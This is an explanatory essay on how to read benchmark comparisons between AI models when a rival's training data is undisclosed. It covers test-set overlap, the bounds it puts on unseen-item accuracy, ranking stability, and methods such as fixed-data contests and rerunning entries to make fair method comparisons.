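# Comparing AI models on benchmarks when a rival's training data is undisclosed

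## How models are compared on benchmarks, and how training data became unknown

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. It has a test set (the questions or tasks), a rule for scoring the answers, and usually a leaderboard, a public table ranking models by score. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right. A model that answers 870 of 1,000 items correctly has an accuracy of 87%. When a company announces that its new model is the best at coding or mathematics, it normally means that the model tops one or more leaderboards.

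These tables have a lot of influence. In 1987, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran a speech-to-text benchmark, and the leading AI systems did no better than plain statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result helped cause 25 years of limited funding. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph.

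Benchmarks of this kind follow a simple procedure, described in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Someone splits a dataset into a training set and a test set. Model builders use the training set however they like, and the organizers then rank the models on the test set. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* calls this split perhaps the most important rule in machine learning.

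People care about accuracy because it estimates how a model will do on further items of the same kind, and it can only do that if the test items were absent from the training data. For example, a program could store every training image of a handwritten digit with the right answer, and pick a digit at random for any other image. Its accuracy would be 100% on the stored images and about 10% on new ones. The 100% would be a real score, but it would give no information about whether the program can read digits.

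Real models can behave a little like this program. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported very strong results on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by others in which GPT-4 solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a tiny sample, and the newer problems may have been harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a drop from all to none.

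### System claims and method claims

Suppose Ana and Ben learn to drive at different schools and sit the same theory test. Ana gets 48 out of 50 and Ben gets 41. One conclusion is that Ana knows the rules of the road better than Ben does. Another is that Ana's school teaches better than Ben's. The conclusion about the schools needs much more support, because Ana may have had twice as many lessons. If her school won't say how many she had, nobody can settle which school is better, but it is still reasonable to think that Ana knows the rules better. (If Ana saw the question paper beforehand, neither conclusion follows.)

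Comparisons between AI models can support two kinds of claim. A system claim is that one finished model does a task better than another, whatever the reason. A method claim is that an architecture (the design of the network) or a training technique is better, and it requires equal training data on both sides. Someone choosing which model to pay for needs only the system claim. Researchers usually want the method claim because they want to know what to build next. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers largely have to justify a new algorithm by showing that it beats the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, served for years as such a benchmark, until methods reached about 99.87% accuracy and researchers came to regard it as solved.

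Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. They conclude that researchers could in principle compare such products as whole systems, but could not reliably infer why one does better than another. This is partly because a product contains more than a language model. It may also include web search, a calculator, filters, or hidden instructions that the company adds to each request, and any of these can change the score.

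For a closed model, even the system claim applies only to one version on one date, because the product can change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which models had to judge whether numbers were prime. When OpenAI replaced its March 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones in June, scores on this test shifted by as much as 60%, although the product names stayed the same.

### From one designer to two parties

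For a long time, researchers could treat a higher leaderboard score as evidence of a better method with little extra work, because the person who designed the test also supplied the training data. An early example is TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech released as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. *Fairness and machine learning* (2021) notes that it already came with the split into training and test data that is typical of later benchmarks. If two teams trained on the TIMIT training set and one scored higher on the test set, their training data could not explain the difference.

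Under this arrangement, teams could try many variants against the same test set and keep whichever happened to score best. Competition organizers limited this by using two sets of held-out data. In the over one hundred contests that Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one set, which determined the public ranking during the contest. The other set was used only once, to decide the final ranking.

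With language models, one designer no longer creates both the training and test data. Developers train the models on text gathered from across the web, in quantities that no benchmark designer could supply. Zhang and colleagues call the result a "two-party specification" of the data. Developers choose the training sets and often keep them private, while other people write the test sets and often publish them. Nobody is in a position to guarantee that the two are separate, because the test's author cannot see the training data and the developer, who can see both, has a commercial interest in the score.

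The change harms claims about methods first. A new technique trained on public data and a commercial model trained on an unknown mixture differ in technique, data and usually size, and any of these could explain a gap between their scores. *RECIPE* (2026), a paper on planning the steps of a practical task from instructional video, shows one sensible way to handle this. It compares its own model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on the same tests with two closed models that it estimates to be roughly a hundred times that size. It therefore presents the closed models' scores as an "upper envelope", an indication of what much more capacity and data can achieve, rather than as a target for its own method.

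The same researchers found that the closed models scored higher on the three datasets kept out of the researchers' own training than on the datasets used in it, while the researchers' models showed the reverse. They considered this consistent with the closed models having already been exposed to those three datasets, and added that outsiders could not check. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers' models had an advantage on the datasets they were trained on, and there was no reason for the closed models to share it.

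### How test questions get into training data

Train-test overlap is the extent to which a model's training data included test items or near copies of them. Many papers call it contamination, but Zhang and colleagues avoid that word because overlap is not always a fault. The serious case is when the training data contained a question with its answer. A match can also come from a news article that the test quotes, or from a stock phrase in exam papers. Test items can enter at any stage of training, whether developers are first training the model on a very large body of text (pretraining) or later adjusting it on smaller, more carefully chosen sets (fine-tuning).

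The most obvious way for benchmark questions to get into training data is by being copied from the web. Benchmark creators post their questions on public sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets and models. When model developers automatically collect web pages, they collect the questions too.

Overlap can also arise when a test's questions are never published, if they are based on material that was already public. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, asks questions about Wikipedia passages, so a model may have trained on the passages behind even the held-out questions. Coding tests that take tasks from public software projects have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified was one such test, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage into training data as one of the company's reasons for dropping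 it.

Benchmark questions can also enter training data through testing itself. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the company that runs it, which may store them and train later models on them. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much benchmark material had reached OpenAI this way in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*. They collected papers from the first year of ChatGPT and found 212 that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of these, about 42%, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed. Balloccu and colleagues counted about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, leaving out work that used only the API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model) because OpenAI's policy was not to train on that traffic.

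That number estimates how many samples researchers exposed to OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it trained on any of them. Where a paper did not mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the researchers had entered the whole dataset, which may overstate the total. Where several papers had used different amounts of one dataset, they counted only the largest, which may understate it. Their stronger point is that a company trying to filter benchmark questions out of its chat logs would miss many of them, because evaluators wrap the questions in instructions, shorten them, or deliberately alter the wording. Some researchers also typed in the correct answers, as worked examples for the model or so that it could grade other answers.

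This route was still open in 2026. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI states that it may train on individuals' use of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Some test owners treat even the API as a risk. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, makes every company it tests agree to retain no data. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, still calls the question set used in these tests "semi-private", because the questions pass through other companies' servers and some may leak over time. When Anthropic made 30-day retention of prompts a condition of using Claude Fable 5, the foundation declined to run its private questions on the model, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. A company can store prompts for a month without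 training on them, but an outsider can't verify that it hasn't trained on them.

### What developers disclose, and why they keep the rest back

In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model's training text contained more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. For pages its own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026, it lists types of site, such as patent and research repositories, but no addresses. It describes the rest in similarly general terms, as datasets from unnamed third parties, text generated by other AI models, and examples of office work it commissioned from experienced professionals. Anthropic gives less detail in the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private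 datasets, and synthetic data.

In-house data is data that a company makes, commissions or holds privately, like the examples OpenAI bought from professionals. Undisclosed training data is any training data that outsiders can neither inspect nor reconstruct from the developer's documents. It includes nearly all in-house data, as well as public web pages if the developer never lists the pages it collected. Published test questions sit on public pages, so unlisted public pages are the most likely source of overlap between training data and test questions. In-house data is more likely to give a rival better training material, which undermines claims about whose method is better even when there is no overlap.

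Developers do disclose dates, though not always the ones an evaluator needs. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered a model's training data, so a question written after that date cannot have been in it. Companies usually publish a "knowledge cutoff" instead. OpenAI lists this as April 30, 2026 on its *GPT-6 Astra* page for software developers, but in the EU summary it gives August 6, 2026 as the latest date for collecting some of the data. The later date is safer for evaluation, because an evaluator who wrote a test in June 2026 and relied on the April date could wrongly conclude that the test was new to the model.

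The best-supported reason developers withhold so much information is competition. Michaelov and colleagues observe that information about language models grew scarcer as the models became competing products, and they attribute this to companies protecting their advantages. A developer that has found a better mixture of data has an obvious motive not to publish it.

Copyright is a likely second motive. Authors and publishers have brought a large and growing number of lawsuits over training on their work. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested models whose parameters anyone can download, using 200 books from a common training dataset. The amount memorized varied widely by model and by book, and in extreme cases they could get a model to reproduce an entire book almost word for word. A published list of training sources would make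 it easier for a plaintiff to prove that a particular book was used. Developers therefore have something to lose by publishing one, though this doesn't prove that they withhold it for that reason.

Secrecy may also improve security, because someone who knows exactly which sites a developer collects from knows where to plant text meant to corrupt the next model. This is a plausible reason to withhold lists of sources, but a much weaker reason for not saying whether the test was in the training data, which matters most for a benchmark. A developer could search its own data for the test questions and publish only the count. In 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, 9 of 30 developers had released either such an analysis or the training data itself. A competitor would learn very little from such a count, although a high one on a test built from books might be useful in a copyright lawsuit.

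## Why a higher score does not show a better model

When a developer reports 84% on a public test but keeps its training data private, outsiders don't know how often the model correctly answers similar questions it has never seen. That rate could be well below 84% if the training data included some of the test questions.

### One score, many possible accuracies

Call the published score S, and let s be the share of test items that appeared in the training data. The model has some accuracy m on those seen items and some accuracy u on the unseen ones. The score is a weighted average of the two:

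S = (1 − s)u + sm

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them were in the training data. The model answers all 200 correctly, along with 640 of the other 800. It scores 84%, but its accuracy on unseen questions is 80%. A model that had seen none of the questions and answered 840 correctly would also score 84%, and nobody could tell the two models apart by score alone.

Solving the formula for u gives u = (S − sm)/(1 − s). This table shows which values of u fit a score of 84%:

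| Share of the test seen in training | u if the model gets every seen item right | u if it gets 95% of seen items right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 10% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| 30% | 77.1% | 79.3% |
| 40% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 73.0% |

Accuracy on leaked questions, m, cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy on unseen questions, u, is at least (S − s)/(1 − s), where S is the score and s is the share of the test that leaked. If seeing a question never hurts, u also cannot exceed S. So if 30% of the test leaked, a score of 84% means accuracy on unseen questions is between 77.1% and 84%. Once s is as large as S, the lower limit is zero, and a model that can't answer any new questions could still get that score.

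Outsiders can sometimes find evidence that a model was trained on test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four base models (models that have only been pretrained) with publicly downloadable parameters. After answering one test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, with their correct answers, though none of these were in its input. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if a model reproduced the question, its options and its answer in full.

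On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, 34.6% of the questions had leaked by this standard. ERNIE scored 59.2%, and the other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9%. The researchers' figures imply that ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions correctly (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). Its lead of eight points over the next-best model therefore came from the leaked questions. The formula's lower limit for u would have been 37.5%, well below ERNIE's 50%, because ERNIE got 24% of the leaked questions wrong even though it could recite them.

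Some of those 293 questions may also have been in ERNIE's training data, since a model can have seen a question without reproducing it in full. The 50% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Qin and colleagues use a harsher correction. They count every leaked item as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first place among the four models to last. This overcorrects. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, ERNIE solved every problem, but 158 of them had leaked. Its corrected score is 3.7%, even though it solved all six problems that showed no sign of leaking. If the leaked items are instead dropped from the total, ERNIE's average is about 84% and it stays in first place. But that figure is probably too high, because a model that can recite 158 of the 164 problems has probably seen the other six. Even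 this unusually direct evidence doesn't settle which correction is closer to the truth, so ERNIE's true rank remains uncertain.

### How much overlap removes a lead

Most comparisons involve a rival with undisclosed training data and a clean model, meaning one whose developer has shown that its training data did not contain the test. Suppose the clean model scores c and the rival scores more. The rival's lead is an illusion if its accuracy on unseen items is only c. Putting c in place of u in the formula and solving for s gives the share of overlap at which the lead vanishes:

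s = (S − c)/(m − c)

If the rival scores 84% and the clean model 80%, leaked test items would account for the whole lead if they made up 20% of the test and the rival got all of them right (0.04/0.20). If the rival got 95% of them right, they would need to make up about 27% of the test (0.04/0.15).

A four-point lead is much easier to explain by overlap on a hard test than on an easy one. If the clean model scores 30% and the rival 34%, an overlap of about 6% is enough, because a leaked item raises the score more when the model would otherwise probably have got it wrong. If the scores are 90% and 94%, the overlap would have to be 40%. Larger leads are harder to explain this way. If the clean model scores 50% and the rival 84%, overlap could account for the whole lead only if 68% of the test had leaked.

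An overlap of 20% is plausible. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper about a tool for searching very large text collections, reports the share of several tests that it classes as contaminated in public training data. In one collection of web text gathered up to 2022, the share was 27.7% for MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and 32.6% for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Mathematics and coding tests were much less contaminated. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had almost no matches in the older collections and 5.5% in a web crawl from January 2025. If a model would otherwise score 80%, an overlap of 5.5% can add at most 1.1 points. These figures are for public collections, and a company's own training data may be more or less contaminated.

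The formula also needs a value for m, and a match in the training data does not guarantee a correct answer. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorization, where the model has stored an item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. A model can memorize items without exploiting them, in which case overlap adds nothing to its score. *CleanScore* (2026) reports an experiment in which leaking an item raised accuracy on its exact wording by 25 points compared with control items. With a gain of that size, a rival scoring 54% against a clean model's 50% would need an overlap of 16% to explain its lead. If it answered every leaked item correctly, it would need only 8%.

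The break-even formula treats seen and unseen questions as equally hard, so it probably overstates how much the rival gains from leaked questions. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less widely. A model would have got many of the easy items right anyway. If the rival would have answered 90% of the leaked items correctly without having seen them, each one adds on average only half as much as in the first example, and a four-point lead requires an overlap of 40% rather than 20%.

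Near copies can cause an error in the other direction. *Soft contamination*, a study of training texts that match test items in substance but not in wording, found that such texts can also improve a model's answers to test items that have no such match. In that case u is inflated, and seen and unseen items are not as separate as the formula assumes.

### When the clean model wins

Now suppose the scores are reversed, with the clean model at 84% and the undisclosed rival at 80%. If overlap can only raise scores, the rival would have scored 80% or less without it, and the clean model would still be ahead. The clean model's developer therefore has evidence for a system claim without knowing anything about the rival's training data. If there was overlap, the true gap could be wider than four points.

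When the rival wins, its score without any overlap between its training data and the benchmark could be higher or lower than the clean model's. Its lead is still some evidence that it is better, especially if the lead is large, but this has to be weighed against how much overlap would explain the lead. Undisclosed training data therefore makes the rival's wins less convincing but has little effect on how we should interpret its losses.

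This inference depends on several assumptions. The clean model's training data has to be free of test items, and a developer can get this wrong even with full access to the data. *Excess Separability* cites work in which paraphrased test items inflated scores and a search for matching strings of words did not find them. The developer may also have tried many versions of its model on the test and published the best result, which inflates a score even when the training data doesn't overlap with the test. Both models need the same harness (the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring code), and the gap between their scores has to be larger than chance would produce on a test of that size.

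Overlap between a model's training data and a benchmark can also lower the model's score. Qin and colleagues describe a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker on Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, the model stated rules from the hidden grading tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. A model that has learned one version of a test can therefore lose points on a revised version. The same could happen if a test's owner corrects mistakes in a leaked answer key.

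The test itself may also be biased against the rival. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. By their account, its organizers picked five models and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. This puts each of the five at a disadvantage against a newcomer that was not used in the selection. In an extreme case, two equally good models could each solve half of a large pool of questions, and a test built only from questions that the first solves and the second fails would give them scores of 100% and 0%. So even if a newcomer had not trained on the test questions, beating one of the five on Humanity's Last Exam would be weak evidence that it is the better model.

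The inference doesn't extend to claims about which method is better. Undisclosed overlap between the rival's training data and the benchmark can only raise the rival's score, with the exceptions above, but the rest of its undisclosed data can be better or worse than the clean model's training data.

### Better data and practice on the test's format

Overlap is one of three ways in which undisclosed training data can produce a high score. Another is more or better data, such as the examples of office work that OpenAI commissioned from professionals. Better data raises u, so the model would keep its lead on new questions. That lead supports a system claim but not a method claim.

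The third cause is practice on the test's format. Someone who has taken fifty multiple-choice exams will do better on the next one than an equally knowledgeable person who has taken none, even if neither has seen its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls the equivalent for language models "training on the test task". Some developers, for instance, add question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from training on the test questions.

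One study compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. This could have meant that developers had become better at training models, that the newer models had memorized more of the test, or that they had practised more on tests of this kind.

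One experiment helps to separate memory of test questions from practice with their format. It used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Evaluators normally run both tests by giving the model the question without a list of options and checking which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Tested this way, the newer models had no significant lead. The researchers then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, listing all four options and telling the model to pick one, and the newer models pulled ahead by roughly as much as on MMLU.

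Memorization of the questions is a poor explanation for this, because it should have helped under both procedures. Skill at multiple-choice questions is a much better explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both MMLU and GSM8K once every model had the same extra practice. The evidence covers models of up to 70 billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current products.

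The three causes lead to different predictions about what happens to the rival's lead when the test changes:

| Hidden cause of the lead | On new questions in the same format | On the same skill in another format | System claim | Method claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with the test | Shrinks or vanishes | Shrinks or vanishes | Not supported | Not supported |
| Practice on the format | Remains | Shrinks | Holds for that format | Not supported |
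| More or better data | Remains | Remains | Supported | Not supported |

Newly written questions, such as the GSM1k set made to match GSM8K, can therefore reveal overlap between the test and the training data, but not practice on similar questions. The three causes also occur together, so a single lead may be partly due to each.

### Do rankings survive when scores are inflated?

A serious objection is that if everyone's score is inflated by similar amounts, the leaderboard will still rank the models correctly. Few people care whether a model's true accuracy is 80% or 84%. They want to know which model is better.

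The best evidence for this comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether years of competition on the same test images had made the scores meaningless. They built a new ImageNet test of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, from a similar period and having paid workers check them under nearly the same instructions. They ran a wide range of existing models on the new images.

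Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test, but the order of the models barely changed. The top model on the old test went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, so the gap between them grew from about 26 points to 28. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If the newer models had merely adapted to the old test images, their advantage should have shrunk.

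Recht and colleagues think the drop came mainly from the new images being slightly harder for the models. When they rebuilt the test from the images that workers had most often judged to fit their label, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Small choices in how they selected images thus moved scores by up to 14 points, with little effect on the models' ranking.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whose new book on benchmarks Quanta Magazine covered in October 2026, builds a general argument on results of this kind. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that rankings do "to a surprising degree". He therefore considers rankings, not scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of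 noisy web images that its creators made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is a strong case for the benchmarks of the 2010s, but within each experiment all the models had the same training data. The standard ImageNet models learned from one fixed training set, which anyone could inspect, and the ImageNot models all learned from ImageNot. Recht and colleagues suggest that the fixed training set may be part of the reason they found no sign of overfitting, since it limits how much models can differ from one another.

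A model's score exceeds its accuracy on unseen items by s(m − u). When two models share a training set, s is the same for both, and their scores are inflated by similar amounts. With undisclosed data, each model has its own s. Suppose two models would both get 80% on unseen questions and both answer every leaked question correctly. If 25% of the test leaked to one and 15% to the other, the first will score 85% and the second 83%, so the leaderboard will rank the first higher even though they are equally accurate on unseen questions. A harder test doesn't create this problem, because it is harder for both models.

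In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo defends benchmarks as a compass that shows the direction of improvement, but doubts that they can certify a level of ability. He also calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks", and says that it does not extend to contamination or to models that have prepared for the test to different degrees. Hardt accepts much of this, and writes in the same essay that unknown training data threatens the validity of rankings because a worse model may simply have crammed better.

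Rankings look much less stable when models have different training data. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ranked 61 language models from six families on each of 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so 1 means that the rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was 0.52, which means that, on average, two benchmarks disagreed about which model was better for roughly one pair in four. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many of these pairs should have been easy to order.

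Unlike the ImageNet experiment, this one compares 24 benchmarks that test different things, and some models may really be better at medicine than at arithmetic. But agreement was also poor between tests of the same skill, averaging 0.55 for the two mathematics benchmarks. When the researchers gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it, the overall average rose to 0.76 and the figure for mathematics to 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore came from what the models had previously learned. The experiment can't show whether some models had more practice on the format or better data on the subject, since the extra training would make up for a lack of either.

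Some evidence favours the objection. Qin and colleagues ran two models with undisclosed training data, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 89 coding tasks and then on versions of the same tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, though its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. A test of only two models is weak evidence about rankings in general, but the result is consistent with a lead of 8 points being harder to overturn than one of 2.

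The ImageNet rankings were also least stable where leads were small. The model in fourth place on the original test, 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new images. Those models had the same training data. When training data differs and outsiders cannot see it, there is even less reason to trust a ranking based on a fraction of a point.

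## Comparing methods on equal training data

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into patches and learns how each patch relates to the others. An older design, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. By 2023, one of Google's vision transformers had scored 90.45% on ImageNet, while the best reported score without extra data for NFNet, a strong family of convolutional networks, was 86.8%. But only the transformer had first trained on JFT-3B, an in-house Google collection of about 3 billion labelled images. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reports that a larger NFNet reached 90.4% after pretraining on a similar in-house collection, so almost the whole gap had come from data and computation.

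A claim that one method is better than another requires similar amounts of computation as well as equal training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a common estimate that pretraining takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A rival that used ten times as many operations would probably score higher even if its method were no better.

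The two methods also need similar tuning, which is the trial-and-error search for good values of settings such as the learning rate (how much the model changes at each training step). Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, the existing method they hope to beat. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review service for the main computational linguistics conferences, asks reviewers to look out for poorly tuned baselines.

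### Retraining one method on the other's data

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had access to JFT-4B, a dataset of about 4 billion images in 30,000 categories. They trained NFNets of increasing size on it, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours per network on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They tuned the learning rate separately for each length of training, and removed near copies of ImageNet's images from JFT-4B to keep test data out of the training data.

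"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" reports that its largest network took about 110,000 core hours and scored 90.3%, or 90.4% with a small change to the final training on ImageNet. Three published vision transformers scored 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.45%. The paper estimates that these would have taken about 120,000, 130,000 and 280,000 core hours on the same chips.

Smith and colleagues found surprisingly little evidence for the common belief that transformers benefit more than convolutional networks from very large amounts of data and computation. Many papers had compared transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet, and the strongest transformers had been pretrained with far more computation than any convolutional network. The researchers concluded that there was no strong evidence that transformers outperform convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

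The experiment supports only that conclusion, not the stronger claim that the two designs are equally good. It used a single test, ImageNet, and the researchers took the transformers' scores from earlier papers instead of retraining them. Those transformers were trained on JFT-3B, so the data was similar but not identical. The comparison of computing time also depends on the hardware. The researchers estimate that on the older TPU-v3 chips, the NFNet would have needed about 250,000 core hours, more than the 210,000 and 230,000 that the two less compute-intensive transformers took.

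This approach takes a lot of computation, but the bigger obstacle for outsiders is that they don't have JFT-4B. They can instead compare methods on data that anyone can obtain. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) did this with ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet. Its new convolutional network, ConvNeXt, matched or outperformed Swin Transformers of similar size when both were pretrained on that dataset. The JFT experiment found a similar result more than a year later, using far more images.

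To compare methods on equal training data, researchers have to know how the rival method works. If a company keeps its method secret as well as its data, outsiders can't retrain it.

### Contests that fix the data

Contest organizers can equalize training data by giving every team the same set. For example, in the 2026 compression contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), teams must shrink a translation model while keeping its quality. Under WMT's rules, every team in the constrained track compresses the same model and may use only a predefined pool of data, so that results are "directly comparable". The organizers then run every entry on the same hardware. In the unconstrained track, teams may pick any model of up to 20 billion parameters and use any additional data.

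The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has divided its speaker-recognition evaluations in a similar way. In the fixed condition, teams may train only on listed recordings, and in the open condition they may add others. In DataComp, a contest for models that link images with text, and DCLM, its successor for language models, the organizers instead fix the training code and the amount of computation, and teams compete to choose the best training data from a common pool. A winning DataComp entry is therefore evidence for a way of selecting data, not for an architecture.

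A track's name doesn't reliably show whether its entrants trained on equal data. WMT's main translation contest also has a constrained track, but in 2025 WMT let its entrants use any data, models and software with an open licence that permitted non-commercial use, so that any research group could replicate the work. WMT relaxed the rules further for 2026. Entrants may use any training data, as long as the finished model has fewer than 20 billion parameters (weights) and they can release those weights for non-commercial use. The organizers publish a list of datasets for the track, with download instructions, but two teams could follow the rules and train on very different data.

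A team that wins this track can claim to have the best small translation model with open weights. That is a useful claim about the system, but the ranking alone doesn't show that the team's technique is better. Entrants must state which tools and training sets they used, so readers can at least look for differences in data that might explain the result.

Even a contest with equal training data shows which method is better only for that amount and kind of data. For example, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports that many researchers thought transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, would overtake convolutional networks only when pretrained on a larger scale. If they were right, a contest with a small training set would favour convolutional networks and one with a large set would favour transformers, and both results would be correct. Few organizers can afford to test methods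 at the scale of a commercial model, so these contests can't test some of the most important claims about methods.

### Rerunning every entry

Organizers can also let teams choose their own training data if the teams submit it for inspection. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, did this in a contest that the OneRec Team describes in *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026). Teams adapted a language model to recommend videos, products, advertisements and live streams, describe items and users' interests, and answer general-knowledge questions. The 50 semi-finalists, out of 1,206 teams, all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and each received a server with four graphics processors. They could use the examples that Kuaishou supplied or build new ones from its records of user activity.

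After the semi-final, the organizers retrained every team's model from the common starting point, using the team's own data, code and settings, within 72 hours in total. They had saved copies of the data beforehand, along with any "teacher" models that had generated training examples. They tested each retrained model five times, compared the average with the team's leaderboard score, and also ran the model on additional test data of the same kind. These checks were sensible because the 50 teams had made 4,861 valid submissions in that round, about 97 each, and with so many attempts some would have scored well partly by luck.

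The organizers then looked for test material in the training data. For recommendations, they measured the similarity between a training history and a test history as the number of distinct items in both divided by the number in either. Two users can have similar histories by chance, so for each test history, the organizers found the most similar history in the data that Kuaishou had released to everyone, and flagged only training histories that were more similar than that. They also flagged items that appeared in the test but nowhere in the released data. People then reviewed the flagged records and how the team had produced them.

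This procedure strongly supports a system claim because it shows that a team's data and code produce the model it submitted, and it makes hidden overlap with the test much less likely. It supports a method claim less well because teams trained on different data. The runner-up, for example, owed much of its success to rewriting item descriptions and choosing a better format for training examples.

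Ablations give better evidence about methods. In these experiments, a single team changes one component and keeps the rest the same. The winning team had its model generate reasoning that led to correct recommendations, then trained it on that reasoning. In ablations, the model did better when the team trained it on the reasoning without the final answer. Because the team kept everything else the same, the improvement can be attributed to the technique.

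Rerunning 50 entries at the limit of 72 hours each would keep one server busy for 150 days. Rerunning is practical when an entry adapts a model with 8 billion parameters, but not when it would mean repeating the pretraining of a leading commercial model. It also requires every entrant to agree to an inspection, which a company that keeps its data secret is unlikely to do.

### Separate tables for public data

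Researchers who cannot inspect anyone's training data can still choose which models to compare. This is common in research on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Search engines use them to find passages similar in meaning to a query. The usual benchmark, MTEB, covers 56 English datasets and seven kinds of task.

In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose improving the embeddings of an ordinary language model by adding one token to the input that summarizes the whole text. They trained on about 1.5 million examples from a public collection that other teams also use, and compared their results only with models trained on public retrieval data. They left out industry models such as Qwen3 Embedding, whose developers had used large amounts of non-public or synthetic data.

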